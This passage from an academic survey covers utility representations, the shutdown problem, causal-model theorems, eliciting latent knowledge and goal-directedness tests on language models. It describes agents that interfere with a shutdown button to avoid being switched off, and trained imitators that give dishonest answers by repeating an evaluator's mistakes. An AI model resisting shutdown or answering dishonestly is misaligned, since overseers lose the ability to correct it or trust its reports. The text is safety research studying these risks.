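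Reinforcement learning usually makes a much stronger assumption, that utility is a discounted sum of rewards for individual steps. Some reasonable goals don't fit that form. Suppose an agent alternates between editing two files, choosing tabs or spaces each time, and either is acceptable so long as both files match. Suppose also that the reward depends only on the current file and the agent's choice. Any such reward that makes "always tabs" and "always spaces" both optimal from either starting file also makes it optimal to use tabs in one file and spaces in the other, because tabs and spaces must both be best choices in each file.

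Adding the last choice to the state solves this problem, and so does a utility node that depends on the whole history. The limit therefore comes from step-by-step rewards, not from using a single number. It affects how far some safety results apply because, as Tarsney points out, the power-seeking theorems in the reinforcement learning literature assume rewards that are separable over time. Tarsney's own analysis allows any utility function over final outcomes.

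### Agents with incomplete preferences

If utility is a single real number, any two options are either ranked or exactly equal. An agent with incomplete preferences may have options that are neither. Suppose answers are scored on task and honesty, and the agent prefers one answer to another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The agent then has no preference between (10, 0) and (4, 4). If these were equal in utility, raising the second answer's honesty score to 5 would make the agent prefer it to the first, but the agent still has no preference between them.

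No single utility function can reproduce this pattern. If (10, 0) and (4, 4) had the same utility, then (4, 5), which is better than (4, 4), would also have to be better than (10, 0). In a diagram for such an agent, the utility would have to be a list of numbers, and a policy would be optimal if no other policy did better on one number without doing worse on another.

Interest in such agents comes partly from the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or interfere to make it less likely that anyone will press it. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent and being shut down is worth 3. If the chance of shutdown is 50% when it leaves the button alone, 10% when it interferes and 90% when it presses the button, the expected utilities are 6.5,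 9.3 and 3.7, so the agent interferes. If shutdown were worth more than continuing, it would press the button.

Thornley's theorem extends this to agents that may not maximise expected utility. It assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by working backwards, and cares about manipulating the button only for its consequences. It does not assume complete preferences, so an agent that has no preference between shutdown and continuing escapes the conclusion. Making both worth exactly 10 would also work, but the slightest improvement to either would restore the incentive. An agent with incomplete preferences can still lack a preference between the two after such an improvement.

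Thornley proposes solving the shutdown problem with an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. Shutdown changes the length, so the agent has no preference about when it happens, but it still tries to do well for any given length. Thorstad argues that technical solutions of this kind greatly reduce performance. For example, an agent with no preference between working for an hour and working for a week would have little reason to prevent an accident that cuts its work short.

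Thorstad also questions whether the problem requires such a solution, using the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it but drops it when asked, so its preference depends on the request. An AI system could have a complete utility function that depends on requests in the same way, represented by an arrow from the request to the utility node. With only that arrow, the system might still have a reason to prevent the request, so the utility might also have to count manipulation as bad in itself, contrary to Thornley's indifference assumption.

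*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) departs further from the single utility node. It models shutdown as a game in which an AI system tries to satisfy a human's preferences and each act has a shutdown instruction attached. Preferences about the instruction must be independent of preferences about the rest of the act. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one value to outweigh another by more than any finite amount, which an ordinary utility node cannot do for gambles. If obeying an instruction is worth 1,000 points, a one-in-a-million chance of disobeying lowers expected utility by only 0.001 points, and a tiny gain on the task can justify it. With a larger weight on obedience, the same gain can still justify a smaller chance of disobeying.

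### Testing language models' preferences

Researchers can also check whether the choices of existing AI systems fit a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these to the choices:

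P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts the difference between the averages, relative to the noise, into a probability. As models became more capable, the fit improved and the utility of a gamble came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

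A utility function can fit a language model's answers to one question almost by definition. The model gives each possible next word a score and picks words with higher scores more often. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this rule is mathematically the same as adding random noise to each word's utility and picking the word with the highest total. A harder test is whether the utilities stay the same when irrelevant features of the question change. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models ranked investments consistently, almost never chose one that was worse in every respect, and were all averse to risk. But moving an option to a different place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly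 a model preferred one of the original two. These shifts changed the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent.

Moral choices are less orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as harm to someone or disloyalty. Each model answered twelve sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely answers all fit a single ranking of the moral principles. The model followed such a ranking at least 90% of the time in only eight sets. Reversing the order of the options changed either the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies in 26 of 30 comparisons. In eight of the 30, it changed whether there was a consistent ranking.

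When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its twelve sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. For three of them, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. This is a problem for studies that find coherence in averages, and Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options. However, Wasson and colleagues read each answer from the first word, before the model could reason, and models that reason first may be more consistent.

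Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model may have several rankings and switch between them. They gave seven models four tasks with 50 items each, including moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all cases, the choices were more inconsistent than a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every item could explain, even when the wording and order of the options were fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

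That result does not rule out the statistical model used by Mazeika and colleagues, which allows more noise for some outcomes than for others, although no choice of variances can produce a true cycle. The inconsistencies also appeared when language models compared the populations of cities, where they reflect confusion about facts rather than conflicting values. One language model placed Denver close to New York in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The number of rankings also differed between language models, with the method finding effectively one for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas. All seven language models were fairly small and open-weight, so the trend in *Utility Engineering* gives some reason to expect stronger ones to be more consistent.

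Wasson and colleagues also tested for mixtures of rankings, which fitted only 13 of the 60 sets. A single ranking fitted more sets, 36, because the test for it was lenient. Suppose a model rates A worse than B 90% of the time, B worse than C 90% of the time, and A worse than C 55% of the time. The ranking A, B, C agrees with all three majorities. But at least 80% of a mixture would have to rank A worse than B and B worse than C, so the model would have to rate A worse than C at least 80% of the time.

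Even a well-fitting utility function may not describe what a model works towards. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of further choices correctly. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the models that if the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

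The models could have done better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the models to try hard. An analyst who put the fitted utility into an influence diagram for the writing task would therefore have predicted an effect of the prize that did not occur. The models may have treated the prize as fictional, or their choices between outcomes may not reflect anything they pursue in other tasks.

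### Splitting utility along causal lines

If a modeller does want several utility nodes, something has to justify adding them. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes that the causal graph should determine the split. The proposal defines the value of x given y as the amount that x adds:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

The condition is that once the direct effects of a variable are fixed, the value it adds depends only on those effects and possibly on its causes. For example, an antibiotic may relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, and a risk factor makes the reaction more likely. Once we know whether the patient has the reaction, the risk factor no longer affects the value of giving the drug.

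Total utility is then a sum with one term for each variable:

u = Σ u(X_i | direct effects of X_i)

Each term that isn't zero becomes a utility node, with arrows from the variable and its direct effects. With 20 yes-or-no variables that each have at most two direct effects, a modeller needs at most 160 values instead of one for each of about a million combinations. If the causal graph changes, the modeller needs to revise only the terms for variables whose direct effects have changed.

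The condition requires the graph to include every shared effect of any two variables. In the earlier example, if the client and the format have no effects in common, the utility must be the sum of their values, X + D. If the utility is really X · D, the modeller has left out a shared effect, such as whether the client can use the code. Once the graph includes that variable, which both the client and the format affect, its value can be a separate term.

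Vassend presents this as a standard for reasonable preferences in many settings, and derives it partly from the view that an action's value should depend only on its effects. A trained system's objective may not have this form. For example, if developers train a system on the minimum of its task and honesty scores, the final reward is a shared effect of both scores. If only that reward has value, the procedure returns the modeller to a single utility node, attached to the reward.

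## Theorems that assume one decision and one utility node

Two recent theorems about capable AI agents assume a diagram with one decision node and one utility node. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Friedl and colleagues prove that some kinds of training cannot guarantee a system that honestly reports its beliefs. The restriction to one decision matters a great deal for the first theorem but hardly at all for the second.

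### Reading a causal model from an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt represent a change to the environment as a local intervention, which replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone. For example, a local intervention could fix the test result at "pass" or swap "pass" and "fail". A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with known probabilities. Hiding an observation from the agent also counts as a change to the environment. The agent knows which change has occurred and chooses a new policy for it, whereas the definition of a response incentive holds the policy fixed.

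The theorem has four main conditions:

- The diagram has one decision and one utility node, and whoever studies the agent knows the utility function.
- The task is unmediated, which means that the decision affects utility only directly. No descendant of the decision is an ancestor of utility.
- The task is domain dependent, which means that no single policy is optimal for every probability distribution over the environment's variables.
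- The environment's variables include all common causes, and each has finitely many values.

For almost all models that meet these conditions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of utility.

The proof looks for mixtures at which the agent's best decision switches. The code example meets the conditions, so we can use it to follow the argument. Suppose an observer knows the utilities (10 for shipping correct code, −20 for shipping faulty code, 0 for holding) but not the share p of code that is correct. The observer hides the test result and announces a mixture. With probability q nobody touches the code, and otherwise someone replaces it with faulty code. Shipping then has an expected utility of

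q · (10p − 20(1 − p)) − 20(1 − q) = 30pq − 20

The system should ship as long as pq is above ⅔. If the observer varies q and sees the decision switch at q = 20/21, p must be ⅔ ÷ (20/21) = 0.7.

To find how often correct code passes the test, the observer lets the system see the result again. With probability q, someone makes the code correct and runs the test normally. Otherwise, someone supplies faulty code and rigs the test to report a pass. If correct code passes with probability a, the system should ship after a pass when 10aq is more than 20(1 − q). If the system switches to shipping at q = 20/29, then a = 0.9. The same method shows that faulty code passes 20% of the time, so correctness affects the test result.

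The observer can also check the opposite direction by forcing the test to report a pass, hiding the result and repeating the first experiment. The switch is still at 20/21, because rigging the test doesn't change the code. If the arrow ran from the test to correctness, with the same overall probabilities, forcing a pass would raise the share of correct code to 91% and move the switch to about 0.73. The observer can therefore tell which way the arrow points from the agent's choices under interventions, but not from its ordinary policy and score.

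The general proof starts with the parents of the utility node and works upstream one variable at a time. It uses mixtures that each leave only one probability unknown.

"Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities and utilities. In one exception, a variable changes only the spread of another variable, not the expected utility of any option. The earlier result on material observations couldn't be this strong, because an observation can be useless across a wide range of models. Here the observer can use mixtures to bring the agent to the point where even a tiny difference in probability would change its decision.

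The theorem shows that the agent's policies across all these changes together contain the same information as a causal model, however the agent stores that information. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a causal model is enough to find optimal policies under these changes. Anyone who extracts the model can use it to optimise a different objective over the same variables.

### Agents that are not quite optimal

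A version of the theorem covers agents whose regret stays below a bound δ under every change. Suppose the code-shipping system can have a regret of up to 0.5. In the first experiment, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.929 and q = 0.976, so the observer's estimate of the share of correct code could range from 68% to 72%. For small δ, the largest possible error grows roughly in proportion to δ. The reconstructed graph contains no false arrows, but it may lack some weak ones, because the observer cannot distinguish a small effect from an error in the estimates.

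Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which affected the other, and a decision with two options. The algorithm had to infer the direction of the arrow between the variables and the probabilities from the agent's decisions alone. The simulated agent chose optimally, except that it picked at random whenever the worse option was within the regret bound. When that bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the options before any intervention, the algorithm found the right direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

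This experiment tests the reconstruction method, not whether training produces causal models. The researchers calculated the agent's choices from the true environment, so those choices already contained the causal information. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes than the theorem requires to still reveal part of the causal model.

### What each restriction does

Allowing only one utility node is a minor restriction here, since merging several into one leaves the optimal policies unchanged. However, the proof requires the agent to maximise expected utility, because it relies on the fact that mixing two interventions averages their expected utilities. An agent that cares about its worst outcomes could switch decisions at a different mixing proportion.

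If the agent makes several decisions, it might also change its rules for the later ones when the environment changes. A switch in the first decision could then reflect those new rules as well as the probabilities the observer wants to find.

If the task is unmediated, the environment's variables have the same distribution whichever option the agent takes, so each switch compares the options' utilities under one unknown distribution. In a mediated task, each option has its own distribution, and a single switch may not be enough to separate these distributions.

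Suppose the system's decision may affect whether users leave, and it receives these utilities:

| | Users stay | Users leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | 10 | −10 |
| Hold | 5 | 0 |

In model A, users leave with probability 20% whatever the system does. Shipping is worth 6 and holding is worth 4. In model B, they leave with probability 30% if it ships and 60% if it holds, so shipping is worth 4 and holding is worth 2. Without intervention, shipping is better by 2 in both models. Forcing users to stay or leave makes the models identical, and swapping the two outcomes makes holding better by 7 in both. Every other local intervention is a mixture of these cases, so the two models always have the same best decision.

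An observer therefore cannot tell from the system's choices whether the system influences its users at all. A safety analyst needs to know this to test for an instrumental control incentive. Richens and Everitt expected their theorem to extend to mediated tasks, because they thought the assumption excluding those tasks mainly simplified the proofs. The example shows that any extension needs further information about the decision's effects.

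They list Markov decision processes among the mediated tasks that their theorem does not cover, even though folding turns such a process into a one-decision diagram. Whether the task is mediated depends on how the modeller draws the diagram. If the diagram includes the later states as nodes, the task is mediated, because the policy affects those states and the states affect utility.

Folding the codebase diagram makes the task unmediated, but it also moves the rules for how the codebase changes into the utility function, which the theorem assumes the observer already knows. The theorem therefore cannot show that the agent has learned those rules, as it was supposed to. Only the probability of each starting state is left to learn, and the theorem does not show that the agent has learned that either, because the task is not domain dependent. Making careful fixes when the codebase is tidy and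 cleaning up when it is messy is the best policy from either starting state. More generally, every finite Markov decision process with discounted rewards has a policy that is optimal from all starting states.

### Honest systems and imitators

Richens and Everitt take the agent's goal as given, whereas Friedl and colleagues study what happens when training does not settle the goal. They examine eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. In this problem, developers want to train a system to report its beliefs, including those about latent variables, which the developers cannot observe. But they can't directly reward the right answer when they don't know it.

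In the code-judging example from the section on optimal policies, the system earns 1 if its answer matches the engineer's verdict and 0 otherwise. The engineer does not directly observe whether the code is correct.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true model of the environment, M*, from the agent's subjective model, Mᴬ. An answer is truthful if it is correct in the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to Mᴬ, given what the agent has observed. They assume that both models contain the same variables, so they don't consider the possibility that an AI system divides up the world differently from people. They also assume that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes.

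An honest answer can be false because the speaker has wrong information or a false model. A football referee with a correct model, whose linesmen are 99% accurate, will sometimes honestly repeat a wrong offside call. Another referee has linesmen who never make mistakes, but falsely believes that someone has bribed them and ignores their correct reports.

A system can also have a true model and still not give honest answers, if its goal is something other than honesty. Suppose the code-judging system can detect flaws that the engineer misses, and compare an honest version with one that imitates the engineer:

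| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest answer | Imitator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious flaw | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Subtle flaw | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

Because the training data contains no subtle flaws, the training environment is ambiguous between the goals of giving the true answer and giving the engineer's answer. In general, goal-environment ambiguity means that two utility functions have the same optimal policies under every training distribution.

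If all the code after training has subtle flaws, the imitator is always wrong, even though it still predicts the engineer perfectly. Friedl and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an agent is optimal for the training objective in training, but elsewhere competently pursues a different goal and does very badly at the original one. Here the "original" goal is the truth, which the developers wanted, though the imitator is still doing what the reward program literally measured.

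### The impossibility theorem

Training may produce an imitator if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside the training data. The precise condition is that training is indifferent between robustly capable agents, which are optimal under every training distribution. As far as the developers know, indifferent training may produce any of these agents.

The proof uses an agent that imitates the evaluator under every distribution. This agent is optimal in training, so training that does not favor one optimal policy over another may produce it, and it repeats the evaluator's mistakes under other distributions. Adding correct labels of the same kind does not help, because the imitator already predicts all of them.

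The theorem does not show that training is likely to produce an imitator, because a real training algorithm may favour some optimal policies over others. Friedl and colleagues suggest ways to train honest systems, such as giving feedback based on what interpretability methods reveal inside the system.

Mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict put an honest system at a disadvantage. Random mistakes need not do so. If the engineer gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of code, the system cannot predict which 10%, so the true answer is still the best guess of the verdict. An honest system that knows the true answer then scores 90%, and no other system can do better.

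### Which honesty results need a single decision

Some of the results use Richens and Everitt's theorem and therefore inherit its restrictions to one decision, one utility node and an unmediated, domain-dependent task:

| Result of Friedl and colleagues | Inherits the restrictions? |
|---|---|
| As an agent becomes more capable, its model approaches the true one (Theorem 7.1) | Yes |
| Honest answers are truthful if an agent is capable enough and has enough information (Theorem 4.1) | Yes |
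| If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest (Theorem 5.1) | Yes |
| Training that is ambiguous between goals may cause goal misgeneralisation (Lemma 1) | No |
| Training may produce an imitator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training (Theorem 5.2) | No |

Theorem 7.1 restates Richens and Everitt's result in terms of belief. The original theorem shows that an observer could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's policies. The restatement treats that model as the agent's beliefs, which requires a further assumption about what beliefs are.

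Theorem 4.1 builds on this. Suppose the agent's observations determine whether the code is correct, so that M* assigns the true answer a probability of 1. As the agent's regret falls, Mᴬ approaches M* and eventually assigns the true answer a probability above ½. The agent's best guess is then always right, so reporting it honestly also means telling the truth.

Only part of Theorem 5.1's conclusion depends on the restrictions. An optimal agent gives the evaluator's mistaken answer because that answer yields more utility, whatever the agent believes. The answer is dishonest only if the agent believes something else, and the proof shows this using the result about accurate models, which requires the restrictions.

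Lemma 1 concerns only which policies are optimal in training and how they score elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues point out that its proof does not need the assumptions about unmediated and domain-dependent tasks, because it requires only that a suitable misgeneralising agent exists. The same argument applies to a coding agent that makes thousands of decisions in a week. If writing good code and writing code that reviewers approve both earn full reward in training, the agent may later pursue either goal.

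The reassuring result, that capable agents are truthful whenever they are honest, is therefore harder to extend to long tasks than the warning about imitators. It may not even cover a system that only answers questions. If the engineer reads the system's explanation before reaching a verdict, the task is mediated, because the answer can change the verdict that determines the reward.

### Replacing the assumptions

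Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the causal model theorem to agents whose actions change their environment. The method in their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), assumes instead that the observer already knows the decision's parents, its children, the children's other parents and all the arrows among these variables. The observer must also know the probability tables of the decision's children, which in the example about users leaving means knowing from the start how shipping affects users.

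With this information, the observer can break the mediation by intervening on the decision's children. In the workshop paper's example, the decision D affects B, B may affect A, and the agent scores 1 if D equals A. The observer forces B to 0 with probability q, so that D no longer influences A, and otherwise forces A to 1. The best decision switches from 0 to 1 at q = 5/7, which implies that A is 0 with probability 1 / (2q) = 0.7 when B is forced to 0. Forcing B to 1 instead gives a probability of 0.1, so B must affect A.

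The method still uses one decision node and one utility node. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe how to convert a diagram with several decisions into one with a single decision, and how to apply the method to partially observable Markov decision processes. If a diagram has several utility nodes, they select one and remove the others. The observer then needs the optimal policies for that utility alone, but a system that maximises the sum of all the utilities may not follow those policies.

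Another approach varies the agent's goal instead of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models*, a 2025 paper by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, shows how to use the policy of an agent that can pursue many goals to recover the probabilities of moving between states. The theorem allows actions to change the environment, so the task can be mediated. According to *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), the theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, follows a deterministic policy and performs well on every goal in the relevant set.

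Nayebi assumes low average regret instead of good performance on every goal, and allows random policies. The proof uses goals that contain a bet. Suppose a quick fix breaks the build 30% of the time. Before making ten quick fixes, the agent must bet on whether at most k or more than k of them will break the build. An optimal agent bets on "more than k" when k is 0, 1 or 2, and on "at most k" when k is 3 or more. Applying the observer's formula to this switch gives an estimate of 25% for the failure rate. With 100 fixes, the switch comes at k = 30 and the estimate is 29.5%. Goals with more attempts therefore require the agent to have a more precise model, while a single attempt reveals little about its model.

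This method recovers the effect of an action on the next state. It generally does not recover how parts of the same state affect each other, or the cross-world counterfactuals that instrumental control incentives depend on.

Nayebi also covers agents that cannot see the full state. These agents bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions. An even bet shows only whether the agent should consider an event more likely than not, so chances of 60% and 90% look the same. To find the probability itself, the observer has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then repeats this with different chances. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and an agent that always chooses optimally, the typical error is at most five percentage points.

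Low regret on such bets also requires memory. The coding agent's note "fine" can mean either that all tests passed or that only minor ones failed. If these two histories call for opposite bets about what users will report, the agent will bet badly after at least one of them. The amount of regret depends on how often such pairs occur and how one-sided the bets are. An agent whose tasks never depend on the difference doesn't need to remember it.

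All these reconstruction methods assume that the agent pursues the goal the observer has in mind. They would give wrong results for an imitator of the kind that Friedl and colleagues describe. Suppose 70% of code is correct but the engineer would approve 75%. An agent that bets on correctness prefers the lottery once its chance of winning exceeds 70%. An imitator bets on the engineer's verdict and switches at 75%, so the observer would wrongly record 75% as its belief about how much of the code is correct.

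## Do trained AI systems behave like optimal policies?

Theorems about incentives describe optimal policies, but safety researchers use them to predict what trained systems will do. This shift is easy to miss. For example, Carey defines an instrumental control incentive by what holds under every optimal policy, but in his thesis abstract he describes it as indicating "an agent's tendency to gain utility by influencing parts of the environment".

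The inference is that every optimal policy does X, a capable trained system is close to optimal, and so such a system will tend to do X. This works only if the system's regret is lower than it could achieve without doing X and the diagram matches the system's situation. For predictions about situations unlike training, the utility node must also represent an objective the system has adopted.

Theoretical work often assumes these conditions. Marklund and colleagues model a very capable agent as the policy that exactly maximises its proxy reward in the true environment. Friedl and colleagues likewise require their robustly capable agents to be optimal. Real systems meet neither standard, so it matters how far short they can fall before the conclusions stop applying.

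### How low regret has to be

In the code example, the only optimal policy ships after a pass and holds after a fail, so every optimal policy responds to the test. "Always ship" ignores the test and has a regret of 4.1. Any policy that ignores the test ships with the same probability p after a pass and after a fail, so its regret is

5.1(1 − p) + 4.1p = 5.1 − p

A system that ignores the test has a regret of at least 4.1, so any system with a lower regret must respond to it. A system with a higher regret might not. The threshold is the value of the test, and the same holds for any observation.

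A system with regret just below the threshold can respond only slightly to whether the result is a pass or a fail. If its regret is δ, its shipping rate after a pass exceeds its rate after a fail by at least 1 − δ/4.1. The guaranteed difference is only about 2 percentage points at a regret of 4, but about 88 at a regret of 0.5.

Weak incentives constrain a system's behaviour only when regret is very low. The report of server outages adds 0.1 to the attainable score, so a system can ignore it and still get 98% of that score. Incentives to influence the world also vary in strength. In the recommender example, polarising users raised the click rate by 20 percentage points with the original click rates, but by only one point when the effect on users was weaker. A recommender trained to within two points of the best click rate must show the political feed at least 90% of the time in the first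 case, but need not show it at all in the second.

### Whether a utility function explains the behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a measure of how well pursuit of the utility explains what a system does, which regret doesn't show. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict the system's decisions by assuming that it pursues the utility than by guessing at random.

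To allow for imperfect agents, the method considers every level of expected utility that an agent could reach and takes the most random policy that reaches it. With one decision, these policies have the form

π(d | c) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, c])

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, its behavior approaches an optimal policy. The analyst picks the β that best predicts the agent's actual decisions, then takes the average log-probability that this prediction assigns to those decisions and subtracts the average that a random guess would assign.

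The paper's example is a mouse that sees whether some cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of the mouse's choice has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a prediction that gives each direction 50%. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a decision with two options.

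We can apply the same calculation to the code example. "Ship if pass" scores 0.69, and the system that misreads one log in twenty scores 0.48. "Always ship" scores only 0.005, although its expected utility is higher than a coin toss's. But if we assume instead that the utility is 1 for shipping and 0 for holding, "always ship" scores the full 0.69. By this measure, the system appears to be optimizing for shipping rather than for good outcomes.

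That second result is too easy to obtain, because any deterministic policy is optimal for some utility function over its own actions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* therefore restricts the candidate utilities to chosen variables, such as the states of the environment. It warns that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative.

The paper tests the measure in a small grid world with a cliff. MEG fell towards zero as the policies became more random. It also fell when the researchers enlarged the goal region and kept the policy optimal, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. However, the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best explained the same policies. Each policy headed for the nearest goal squares, as an agent that wanted only those squares would. Behaviour in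 one environment can therefore suggest a narrower goal than the one the policy optimises.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that a measure of it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They point out that if the grid contains no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that is looking for cheese. MEG gives every policy a score of zero in that case, which seems reasonable, since nothing the mouse does is evidence either way. Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and these goals lead to different behaviour if someone replaces the cheese with bread. Researchers who treat the utility node as a predictive fiction can accept the paper's conclusion, but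 they still have to choose among goals that fit equally well.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) suggest a definition of goal-directedness that is easier to compute. They ask whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, and test the idea in toy decision processes.

### Tests on language models

A language model that does badly on a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's score with the score it could reach by making full use of its own abilities:

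goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (attainable − random)

All three terms are expected scores. A model with limited abilities can still get 1 if it makes full use of them.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. To find the score the model could attain, the researchers first had it only estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. Other tasks required dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, building those towers despite random disturbances, or doing everything at once.

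The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks, running each model 30 times on each task. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. In influence diagram terms, further measurements had value of information, but the models mostly did not take them.

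Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests the measure captures something stable about a model. In a test, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its work, but it still scored well below what was attainable.

These models are much weaker than those of late 2026, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before answering because those often invented the environment's replies. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short, which could also explain the results. A model that skips measurements for that reason might be close to optimal for an objective that includes brevity. The analyst would then have specified the wrong utility node, and the assumption of low regret could still hold.

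*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model navigated grids that it could see in full, and each move was compared with the optimal policy. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids, 79% on 15-by-15 grids and 67% in mazes without loops. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

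Some of the grids contained a key, and these come close to a direct test of incentive analysis:

| Grid | What an optimal policy does | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the goal | Takes the key | Took it in 100% of runs |
| There is no door | Has no use for the key | Took it in 17% of runs |
| Two routes are equally short, one with a useless key | Takes either route | Picked up the key in 67% of runs |

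The model behaved as the theory predicts when every successful policy needed the key. When there was no door, the graph had no path from the key to utility and therefore no instrumental control incentive, but the model sometimes took the key anyway. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. When two routes are equally good, optimality does not determine which one the agent takes, and the model's habits appear to have determined its choice.

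They also trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry, with about 75% of squares correct at best. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than from failing to pursue the goal. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. Changing the model's internal activity at single layers also did not reliably change its moves, so nobody has yet shown that the model uses these maps to choose its moves.

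### Whether reward becomes the goal

The utility node in a diagram of a trained system usually stands for the reward the system received in training. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we should not expect reinforcement learning to produce systems whose main goal is reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's routines for recognising, picking up and binning rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened any computations about the button.

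Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people do not make that their overriding aim.

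Theorems also show that certain learning algorithms converge to an optimal policy, but they assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. As Turner points out, a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself, so the theorems do not show that training will find a highly rewarded action that the agent never tries.

An agent's behaviour alone gives little evidence of whether it is pursuing reward or the things that produce reward. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if some variables d-separate an agent's decisions from a later outcome, the agent will look at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. For example, if the robot can affect its reward only through the rubbish in the bin, its behaviour fits a desire for binned rubbish at least as well as a desire for reward.

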